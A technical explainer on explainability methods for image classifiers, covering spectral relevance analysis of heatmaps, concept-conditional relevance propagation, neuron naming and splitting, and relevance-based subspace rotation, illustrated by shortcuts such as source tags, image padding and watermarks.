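For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the neural network 81.60%. Average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks images of a class above all others. In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the tag in the bottom-left corner. The classifiers differed similarly on "boat", where the Fisher vector classifier relied on the water below the boat. It predicted "aeroplane" when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph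 of a shipwreck on land.

They also edited the photographs to check that the score depended on the tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's score hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

These edits show the effect on individual images. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horse photographs with the tag than of those without it, while the neural network's share differed little between the two groups. But four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, so the Fisher vector classifier must have had other ways of recognising horses.

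### The steps of spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such strategies without someone having to study every heatmap. For one class, the procedure is:

1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is roughly the logarithm of the number of images (about 6 for 300 images).
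4. Turn the links into a matrix and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which suggests a number of clusters, and assign the heatmaps to that many clusters.
6. Look at the photographs and heatmaps in each cluster and decide what they have in common.

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that any explanation method, not just LRP, could in principle supply the heatmaps.

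Steps 3 to 5 are a standard technique called spectral clustering, and four heatmaps are enough to show how it works. Suppose A and B highlight a corner of the image, C and D highlight the middle, and B and C are slightly similar. The similarity matrix W might be:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

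The sum of a row is the heatmap's degree, which is 1 for A and D and 1.1 for B and C. Placing the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and subtracting W gives the graph Laplacian, L = D − W:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Now give each heatmap i a number fᵢ. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, shows, the Laplacian then measures how much these numbers differ between linked heatmaps:

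fᵀLf = Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over all pairs

An eigenvector of L is an assignment f of numbers to the heatmaps for which Lf = λf. If the squares of the numbers add up to 1, the eigenvalue λ equals the sum above. The constant assignment always has eigenvalue 0. Any other eigenvector with a small eigenvalue gives clearly different numbers to some heatmaps but nearly equal numbers to strongly linked ones, which is possible only if the heatmaps form groups with weak links between them.

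If B and C had no link, A and B could share one number and C and D another without any disagreement. The eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros always equals the number of disconnected groups. With the weak link of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), and its signs separate A and B from C and D. With more heatmaps and groups, each heatmap's entries in the first few eigenvectors serve as its coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the points.

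The gap is harder to identify when groups overlap. If the link between B and C is as strong as the others, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414, and the gaps after the second and third are equally large. Von Luxburg also warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how one builds the links and that the rules of thumb for choosing k have no firm theoretical basis. For the PASCAL photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the links by distance and when they used grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

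### Four clusters of horse heatmaps

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues settled on four clusters and interpreted them as four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in portrait photographs
- detecting the source tag in landscape photographs
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding

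Clustering the photographs themselves and clustering the neural network's heatmaps both gave the largest gap after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The four clusters therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and grouping the photographs by appearance would probably not have revealed them.

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) later used the method's clusters to label images that contain a shortcut, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied the method to brain scans.

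### The neural network's aeroplane shortcut

The neural network had seemed sound on horses, but it used a shortcut for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they first looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. They then compared the classes' eigenvalues, and "aeroplane" stood out because it had several unusually large gaps between eigenvalues. In one small cluster, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

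The cause was the padding they had added to the photographs. The network needs square inputs, so they had extended each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips above and below the picture, and the network had learned to treat such strips as evidence for the class.

To test this explanation, they produced the square images in other ways. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, strips of a random uniform colour less, and sky-blue strips less still. Noise might disturb a network for other reasons, so the results for photographs without aeroplanes are stronger evidence. In those photographs, strips of a suitable uniform colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirrored content and cropping lowered it. Uniform strips had a larger effect in the roughly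 3,800 landscape photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait photographs, which need it at the sides.

The network used the padding as evidence for "aeroplane", but most of the relevance was on the aircraft, and it could recognise most aircraft without the padding. A classifier can therefore rely mainly on the right object and still produce false alarms on images of plain sky.

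### When a cluster is not a strategy

Clustering groups heatmaps that are similar cell by cell, so the result depends heavily on where the relevance falls. Suppose two heatmaps each have a relevance of 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. The distance between them is √2 if the cells differ, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners, and 0 if the cells are the same, even if the relevance falls on a source tag in one photograph and a hoof in the other. The method can therefore split one strategy into several clusters or put several strategies in one cluster.

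SpRAy split one strategy for the horse photographs into two clusters, portrait and landscape. The classifier relied on the tag in both. The clusters probably separated because SpRAy converts all heatmaps to the same square format, which changes the tag's position or proportions differently in tall and wide images. The classifier had three strategies if we count them by the cue it used.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar split in a network that plays Video Pinball. For about half of the recorded game, the network kept sending the ball through the same scoring element. SpRAy divided this phase into two clusters, one for moments when the ball was high on the screen and one for when it was low.

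Merging is harder to detect because it leaves nothing unusual to inspect. The neural network's horse heatmaps formed one cluster, but they vary with the horses' positions and poses, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the network recognised all the horses in the same way. A tag that appeared in a different place in each photograph might not have formed a cluster either. The PASCAL photographs were a favourable test for SpRAy because both shortcuts it revealed were in nearly fixed positions, and the Fisher vector classifier is especially likely to learn position-specific shortcuts, since it has separate weights for different image areas.

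The eigenvalues gave little indication that the Fisher vector classifier treated plain background in the upper half of the image as evidence for "aeroplane". This was easier to see when Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped the heatmaps in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

Planting a shortcut tests SpRAy more directly. In *This looks more like that* (2021), researchers inserted an artefact into 20% of the training data and applied SpRAy to LRP heatmaps. SpRAy put almost all the images into one cluster, and its F1 score for finding the artefact was 0.04, where 1 is perfect. In another setting it scored 0.91, so its success depends strongly on the case.

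The number of clusters is also partly the analyst's choice, since an algorithm such as k-means returns as many as it is set to return. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) reports a rerun of SpRAy with the number fixed at four, which produced two main clusters and two small ones of 14 and 4 images. A very small cluster might reflect a rare shortcut or just a few odd heatmaps.

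A person then has to name each cluster, and the obvious name can be wrong. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both used hurdles as evidence. But the neural network's heatmaps showed relevance on the jumping horse and the rider's knees, with almost none on the hurdle. The horse's pose could explain the network's better results, since photographers tend to take these pictures from the front, where the horse looks tall and narrow. Editing the hurdles out would show more directly whether the network used the hurdle or the pose, as editing did for the source tag.

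### Larger datasets and hidden layers

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a separability score, τ, and inspected the highest-scoring classes first. The score uses the coordinates from the eigenvectors to compare the distances between clusters with the spread within them.

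In a simplified example on a line, one cluster has points at 0 and 2, and another has points at 10 and 12. The squared distances of the two cluster means from the overall mean add up to 50, and the squared distances of the points from their own cluster means add up to 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second cluster moves to 3 and 5, the ratio falls to about 1.1. Anders and colleagues average this kind of score over several clusterings of the same class, so τ doesn't depend on a single choice of the number of clusters.

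They used high scores to find several likely shortcuts. In the class "garbage truck", one cluster consisted of photographs with the same watermark. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, one cluster consisted of photographs in which the heads of shop mannequins had high relevance.

To check the ranking, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 random ones, and judged which contained a shortcut. Among the top 20, classes with higher scores were more likely to contain shortcuts. In the other two groups, the ranking predicted shortcuts at close to chance level, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained them. An auditor can therefore use τ to decide which classes to examine first, but a low τ doesn't rule out a shortcut.

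An experiment with handwritten digits showed that the method can miss a shortcut. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. They then coloured all the validation images to test whether each network had learned to associate the colour with its digit. For most digits, τ was high when the network had learned the shortcut and near zero when it had not. But the network for the digit 8 often labelled coloured digits as 8, and its τ was still near zero. For the digit 1, τ was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. They also kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate. Ordinary heatmaps add these together, which would make a colour shortcut harder to find.

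SpRAy can also cluster the relevance of neurons in a hidden layer. Delzer and Bender point out that this can separate features that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to several layers of VGG-16. For the classes "laptop" and "mountain bike", the clusters separated best at the input. The most distinct clusters there contained nearly identical pictures of a laptop on a white background, and mountain bike pictures with a grey border and a watermark.

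For "swimming trunks", the clusters separated best in a hidden layer. The two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third suggested a shortcut, because all its pictures showed men's bare upper bodies. The most distinct clusters are therefore not always the most suspicious, so someone who knows the task still has to judge them. Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex shortcuts separate better in deeper layers, which fits these three classes but needs a larger test. Relevance in a convolutional layer still has a position in the image, so clusters there can reflect where a feature appears unless one first sums each channel's relevance over all positions, as Dreyer and colleagues did.

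## The watermark in the "safe" class: relevance conditioned on channels

SpRAy works best when a shortcut leaves a similar mark in many heatmaps, so it can miss a watermark whose position varies. Some ImageNet photographs, including some of safes, have watermarks in thin white lettering that is hard to see. Achtibat and colleagues found these watermarks using CRP. In a single photograph, they identified the channels through which the lettering contributed to the score, then searched for other classes in which one of those channels was relevant.

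### Masking the backward pass

A network with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 scores. Ordinary LRP selects one score to start from and sets the others to zero, because otherwise the heatmap would mix the evidence for every class. CRP makes the same kind of selection in hidden layers by setting the relevance of all neurons outside a chosen group to zero before continuing the backward pass.

The selections form a condition set, θ. To see how fur contributes to the class "dog", for example, one selects the "dog" score in the output layer and a fur channel in some hidden layer l. The message from neuron j in layer l to neuron i in the layer below is then

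Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ(x | θ)

mⱼ = Σ δ(j, c), summed over all c in θₗ

Here x is the image, θₗ contains the conditions for layer l, and θ contains those for the layers above it. The term δ(j, c) is 1 if j and c are the same neuron and 0 otherwise, so the mask mⱼ is 1 for selected neurons and 0 for others. In a layer without conditions, mⱼ is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the basic LRP rule.

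Two conditions in the same layer act as an "or", because relevance can pass through either neuron. Conditions in different layers act as an "and", because relevance has to pass through a selected neuron in each layer. In a convolutional layer, a condition selects a channel at every position in the image.

The other propagation rules replace the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ and leave the mask unchanged. For most of their experiments, Achtibat and colleagues used the two-rule composite with the epsilon rule near the output. In the first convolutional layer, they used the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

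### Splitting the worked example by hidden neuron

The small network from the explanation of LRP has hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its score is 2h₁ − h₂. For the input (1, 2), the basic rule gave relevance 0 to x₁ and 5 to x₂. Conditioning on one hidden neuron at a time splits this result:

| Relevance passing through | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
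| h₂ | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The relevance of x₁ was zero because two opposing contributions cancelled. The conditional results always add up to the ordinary one, because each message is proportional to the relevance of the neuron it comes from. CRP separates the two paths, but like LRP it doesn't account for neurons switching off, as h₂ does when x₁ falls to 0.5.

The choice of rule also affects the split. Applying the basic rule to the score and the positive-only rule to the hidden neurons, which is close to the arrangement for VGG-16, again gives (2, 4) for h₁ but gives (−1, 0) for h₂. With the positive-only rule throughout, the conditional heatmap for h₂ would be blank.

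### Adding up relevance by channel, region and layer

A channel's share of the score is the sum of its conditional heatmap over all pixels:

R(x | θ) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

A feature's total relevance can differ from how prominent it looks in a heatmap. In a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more than the eye, although the eye stood out more in the heatmap. If fur had a total relevance of 6 spread evenly over 3,000 pixels and the eye had 2 spread evenly over 100, each eye pixel would be ten times as bright as each fur pixel.

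Summing relevance over only the pixels in one region shows which channels matter there. In a photograph of a tabby cat with flowers below it, the most relevant channel overall (5.8% of the relevance) responded to cat heads and fur. The heatmap also showed a little relevance on the flowers, where the leading channels were one for flowerpots (6.1% of the area's relevance) and one for pasture (5.4%). The plants were therefore weak evidence for "tabby cat", which the whole-image ranking had not shown.

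A concept atlas repeats this calculation across the image. An algorithm divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and the atlas colours each patch according to its most relevant channel and adds a pattern for the second most relevant. In the atlas for the Northern Flicker, the second most relevant channel on the bird's red-striped tail was one for red spots. Every patch has a most relevant channel, even if the patch has almost no relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues can leave out patches whose average relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the maximum.

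The messages between two layers also show which lower channels a chosen channel depends on. Summing the messages from channel j to channel i over all positions in both gives the strength of one link in a composition graph. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel the researchers named "animal on branch" drew most of its relevance from lower channels for wood and colourful feathers. Extending the graph down another layer requires a separate backward pass for each of these lower channels, because their relevance would otherwise mix.

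Because the positive-only rule ignores negative contributions, such a graph can show what activated the channel but not what held it back.

### Choosing reference examples by relevance

A channel is just an index until someone works out what it responds to. The usual method, activation maximisation, ranks the images in a dataset by how strongly they activate the channel and displays the top few. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which ranks the images by the channel's relevance instead. The ranking can use either the sum over the channel's positions or the largest single value:

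T_sum(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

T_max(x) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

A strongly active channel can have no relevance. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, a₁ − a₂) from two channels. If an image gives a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 12, the neuron outputs 0 and has no relevance to pass back. If another image gives a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 1, the neuron outputs 3 and the first channel can receive relevance. Activation maximisation would choose the first image to represent the first channel, and relevance maximisation would choose the second.

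The images that most activated one VGG-16 channel showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but the channel was most relevant to the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". In the top alligator image, it ranked second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1% of the absolute relevance (the total with minus signs ignored). In the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

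In a network that classifies birds, the weights of two first-layer channels independently support the relevance ranking. Mostly green images activated both channels most strongly, but the relevance ranking suggested that the network used one of them to detect yellow. That channel has large weights for green and suppresses blue, the opposite of yellow, whereas the other suppresses red.

Relevance maximisation was also less sensitive to the choice between the sum and the largest value. For one channel, it selected maritime scenes with either choice, while activation maximisation with the largest value selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. The examples selected by relevance may still be unrepresentative, because relevance is proportional to the class score at the start of the backward pass, so the ranking favours images that the network classifies with confidence. Achtibat and colleagues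 recommend looking at both kinds of example. Activation shows what a channel can respond to, and relevance shows which of those responses contribute to predictions.

Users can also choose the class in the condition set. One channel's most relevant images included many kinds of objects. Separate rankings for the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen" showed red berries, red stripes and red combs, which made it clearer that the channel responds to red.

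### From one photograph of a safe to other classes

The heatmap for the photograph of a safe was strongest in a horizontal band across the middle, where the watermark is. Achtibat and colleagues summed each channel's relevance within this band, in the tenth of the thirteen convolutional layers of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. The most relevant channels included 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486. The images that most strongly activated these channels suggested thin white strokes but not a watermark. The images in which the channels were most relevant suggested white strokes in written characters.

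To find out how much the prediction depended on the lettering, the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero, one after another. This reduced the network's confidence, but the channels were not decisive for recognising the safe, so the network evidently relied on other evidence too.

The same test gave a different result for "swimming trunks", the class in which SpRAy had found a cluster of men's bare upper bodies. In a photograph of a man standing in water, the five most relevant channels responded to the upper body, skin, hair and water, but not to the trunks. When the researchers silenced the channels most relevant on the man's skin, confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly.

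Both tests used one photograph, so they don't show how the network treats safes or swimming trunks in general. Silencing 20 channels may not remove all of the watermark's influence, since other channels can respond to the same lettering. Editing the watermark out of the photograph would test the network's dependence on it more directly, as removing the source tag did for the horses.

Next, the researchers ranked classes by the relevance of channel 361. They found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Heatmaps conditioned on channel 361 and the correct class showed relevance on the lettering, which supports the conclusion that these classes share a shortcut. The search works wherever the watermark appears, but someone must first notice the shortcut in at least one image.

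Channel 361 was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, where thin white lines are legitimate evidence. Deleting the channel from the network (pruning) would therefore remove a shortcut from some classes and useful evidence from others. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes. The loss of accuracy on pumas and spider webs is inferred from the heatmaps, so an auditor would need to measure it by comparing each class's accuracy before and after pruning.

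An experiment on skin lesions tested a shortcut on more images. In a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, channel 248 of the last convolutional layer responded to colourful plasters. The researchers blended that layer's activations for a plaster in one photograph into its activations for 160 photographs without plasters. On average, the score for melanocytic naevus, a benign mole, rose more than any other. Replacing plasters with plain skin in 25 photographs, again by changing the activations, lowered that score. The researchers changed all the channels in the affected area, so the results show the effect of the plaster as a whole, not of channel 248 alone.

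### Channels that activate alike

The four channels for buttons and keys, whose relevance differed between laptops and remote controls, came from a search for channels with similar activations. To compare channels q and p, Achtibat and colleagues took the reference examples for q and listed both channels' activations at every position. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos = (z_q · z_p) / (‖z_q‖ ‖z_p‖)

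Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the result lies between 0, when the channels are never active in the same place, and 1, when their activations are proportional. The researchers averaged this value separately over the examples for q and the examples for p, then took the mean of the two averages.

By this measure, channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 belong to one cluster, but merging them to simplify the explanation would hide differences in their relevance. For both laptops and remote controls, the round-button channels (7 and 94) had relevance of the opposite sign to the keyboard-layout channel (357). Channel 446 had little relevance for either class and mattered more for "typewriter keyboard".

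Merging the four channels would add positive and negative relevance, much as ordinary LRP did for x₁ in the worked example, and hide a distinction the network seems to use to tell laptops from remote controls. The researchers illustrate the opposite signs with example photographs but don't report how consistently they occur across each class. Checking many laptops and remote controls would show whether the network uses this distinction as a general strategy.

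### Which layer to examine and how many channels

The layer a user chooses for CRP determines what kinds of parts the prediction splits into. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more specific patterns such as animal heads. Achtibat and colleagues recommend starting with the later layers, because their channels are more closely tied to particular classes.

Even there, a display of five channels leaves out much of the evidence. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the top 58 of the 512 channels accounted for 85% of the positive relevance on average across 250 images, and the top 100 accounted for 95%. About 300 channels played no part in a typical prediction.

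Silencing the 14 most relevant channels reduced the network's confidence by 85% on average, and silencing 20 reduced it by 95%. This shows that the ranking identifies channels that affect the output. The remaining channels may still matter to an audit, since a shortcut can contribute to a score without being necessary for the prediction.

Choosing a layer is harder in networks with skip connections, because relevance can bypass a layer. In ResNet34, which has such connections, one layer carried about 52% of the relevance and another only 0.6%. Silencing every channel in the latter still left average confidence above 80%. CRP can rank channels even in a layer that carries little relevance, so an auditor should first check how much relevance passes through the layer.

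### Errors in naming channels

The assumption of one concept per channel fails when several channels share a concept or when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated patterns. Even when the assumption holds, a person usually has to name the concept after looking at a few images.

Prominent objects in those images can be misleading. One channel's reference examples included a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a drilling machine with a blue spark. Achtibat and colleagues admit that these details distracted them from what the channel was responding to, which was stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks elsewhere in the drilling picture. They found this by cropping each image to the area that could affect the channel's most active neuron and blacking out parts with less than 40% of the maximum relevance.

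A channel's name can also give the wrong idea of its role. The researchers named one channel "animal in dry grassland", which suggests that it detects scenery. In a photograph of a leopard, the channel's heatmap covered both the vegetation and the animal, and its composition graph included a lower-layer channel for dotted textures. An auditor who relied on the name might have reported a background shortcut and overlooked the leopard's spots.

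Some channels are hard to name. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels had relevance on the face, but their reference examples didn't make clear what the channels had detected there. A lack of variety in the dataset can also make channels hard to name. If the dataset contains only birds, the examples for a channel may share a species, a colour and a pose. Adding ImageNet photographs made it easier to see that one channel responded to dots and another to red spots.

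Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied how well different tests detect a wrong name for a neuron. They treat a name as a prediction of which images will activate the neuron. In their example, a neuron activates for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct name is "pet". Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the name, and precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

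| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people only the most strongly activating images and asking whether a name fits them tests recall. If the right name is "pet", this test can't rule out "animal", which is too general. Measuring precision would rule out "animal" but not "dog", which is too specific.

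Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on 18 such measures, both starting with correct names. In the first, they removed half of the matching labels at random to imitate a name that is too specific. In the second, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate a name that is too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when they added labels, because the extra labels were on images that are not used to calculate it.

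Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of neurons when images were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the images were top activators and half were random.

These results concern names for what activates a neuron, so the percentages don't transfer directly to names based on relevance. But naming a channel from a common theme in eight highly relevant images has the same weakness, because it ignores the images further down the ranking. For channel 361, "white lettering" describes many of the most relevant images but is too specific to predict what activates the channel, since whiskers and webs also activate it. "Thin white lines" is a better prediction of activation, but it would not alert anyone to the watermark. To test either name, an auditor could label a random sample of images for lettering and for thin lines, and correlate the labels with the channel's activation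 and its relevance.

### Segmentation and object detection

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and an object detector draws boxes around objects and labels them. An ordinary heatmap often adds little for these networks because it resembles the predicted outline or box. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues) adapts CRP to both tasks by changing where relevance starts. For segmentation, it starts from the chosen class's scores at all pixels assigned to that class, or at only some of them, such as those on the wheels of a bus. For detection, it starts from the class score of a single box. The rest of the backward pass stays the same.

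Starting from one box helps when a picture contains several objects. In a photograph of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, but its conditional heatmap covers mainly the giraffe in the chosen box. Dreyer and colleagues also found, in four networks, that silencing the most relevant channels lowered the output more than silencing the most active ones.

The context score measures how much a channel relies on an object's surroundings. It is the fraction of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's known location, averaged over many images. To check the scores, the researchers altered the backgrounds and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score was 0.69 with CRP heatmaps and 0.25 with Grad-CAM. Activation maps reached 0.65, but they greatly overestimated the use of context.

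Person channels mattered for detecting surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Silencing person channels affected surfboard detection more than silencing surfboard channels affected person detection. In some photographs, silencing three background channels made the network miss the surfboard.

Channels for dogs were similarly relevant for detecting frisbees. When the researchers painted a dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Silencing the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% on average in photographs with dogs, and had no significant effect in photographs without them. The network therefore uses dogs as evidence for frisbees, but it is uncertain how much they affect detection. Other channels may also carry information about the dog, or painting it out may have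 changed something else that the detection depended on.

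## The basketball class: sub-strategies as directions across neurons

CRP treats each channel as one concept, but training doesn't ensure that channels and concepts match one to one. If a channel responds to both dogs and mazes, its relevance doesn't reveal which of them contributed to a prediction. If forty channels each carry a little of the evidence for a ball, none looks important alone. Chormai and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing a layer's channels with directions that combine them, which is how they obtained the four parts of the "basketball" score. A smaller change is to keep the neurons and split those that respond to several patterns.

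### Splitting a neuron by what activates it

ResNet-50, a widely used network with skip connections, has a polysemantic neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that the different patterns reach the neuron through different neurons in the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most strongly, they compute the contribution of every neuron i in that lower layer:

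Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

This is gradient times input, starting from a neuron instead of a class score. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into two groups, and each group counts as a "virtual" neuron. The method assigns a new image to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to the image's own.

For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, a₁ + a₂), where a₁ responds to fur and a₂ to the walls of a maze. An image of a dog with lower-layer activations (3, 0) and an image of a maze with (0, 3) both give the neuron an activation of 3. The contributions to that activation are (3, 0) for the dog and (0, 3) for the maze, so they distinguish the two images.

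To test the method, the researchers cropped each image to the area that activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. PURE separated the crops better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's layer, which reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, those activations also varied with unrelated boats and aeroplanes. Splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, so most neurons in the layer probably respond to one main pattern.

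CLIP can separate images that a neuron apparently treats alike. One neuron seemed to detect triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills, but CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses would keep them together.

PURE assigns each image to one virtual neuron, so it can't divide an activation that two patterns cause together in the same photograph. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, divide the neuron's incoming weights instead. Suppose a neuron computes 2q₁ + 2q₂ + q₃ before its non-linear step, where q₁ is active for dogs, q₂ for oceans and q₃ for both. DUNE clusters the contributions, much as PURE does, and builds two subunits:

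dog subunit = 2q₁ + 0.5q₃

ocean subunit = 2q₂ + 0.5q₃

An input that clearly matters more for one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the remaining inputs equally. The subunits always add up to the original sum, so the network's output stays the same.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. They measured how similar each unit's most activating images are to one another, and the score rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The best of these scored 56.9, and using its approximate activations lowered the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%. Coherence ratings from a panel of three vision-language models were higher for features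 from a matrix factorisation than for DUNE's subunits, though that method reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the subunits linked to an object, such as a cake, in a model that writes image captions. At several rates of successful removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than they did after suppressing whole neurons or autoencoder features. This is better evidence than similar-looking images because it shows the subunits affect the output selectively. But DUNE treats each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may encode the same concept, and DUNE doesn't combine evidence spread across a layer.

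### Rotating a layer without changing the prediction

Chormai and colleagues carry out their rotation in a virtual layer, which they insert after an existing layer with D neurons. It multiplies the activation vector a by an orthogonal matrix and then reverses the step. The columns of the matrix form K blocks, U₁ to U_K. Each block defines one subspace, in which the activation vector has the coordinates hₖ = Uₖᵀa. Adding the subspaces back together gives

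a′ = Σₖ Uₖhₖ = Σₖ UₖUₖᵀa = a

The prediction therefore stays the same, but relevance flows through the new coordinates in the backward pass. Masking all but one subspace gives a heatmap for that subspace, just as CRP gives one for a channel.

Applying the basic rule to the second rotation gives the relevance of subspace k:

Rₖ = Σⱼ ((Uₖhₖ)ⱼ / aⱼ) Rⱼ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc)

Here c is the context vector, with entries cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, so it measures relevance per unit of activation. If the relevance comes from gradient times input, c is the gradient. The activation vector describes what the layer detected in an image, and the context vector describes how the later layers responded to it. A subspace has high relevance when both vectors have large components in it that point the same way.

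In the small network from the explanation of LRP, the hidden neurons had activations (3, 1) and relevances (6, −1), so the context vector is (2, −1). If we replace the two neurons with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the first direction has relevance (4/√2)(1/√2) = 2 and the second has relevance (2/√2)(3/√2) = 3. The total is still 5, but the explanation no longer contains negative evidence. Chormai and colleagues propose two criteria for choosing a rotation.

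### The most relevant direction

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the direction or subspace with the highest average relevance over many images of a class. For a single direction u of length 1, the quantity to maximise is

E[(uᵀa)(uᵀc)] = uᵀE[acᵀ]u = ½ uᵀΣu, with Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

where E is the average over the data. The second step replaces acᵀ with the average of itself and its transpose, which leaves the value unchanged. To keep the length of u fixed, one subtracts a penalty ½λ(uᵀu − 1) and sets the derivative to zero:

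Σu = λu

The solution is therefore an eigenvector of Σ, and its average relevance is λ/2, where λ is its eigenvalue. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the best d-dimensional subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues. In the small network, the eigenvalues are about 12.07 and −2.07, so the best direction has a relevance of about 6.04 and the other about −1.04. The best direction can have more relevance than the entire score because the other direction's relevance is negative.

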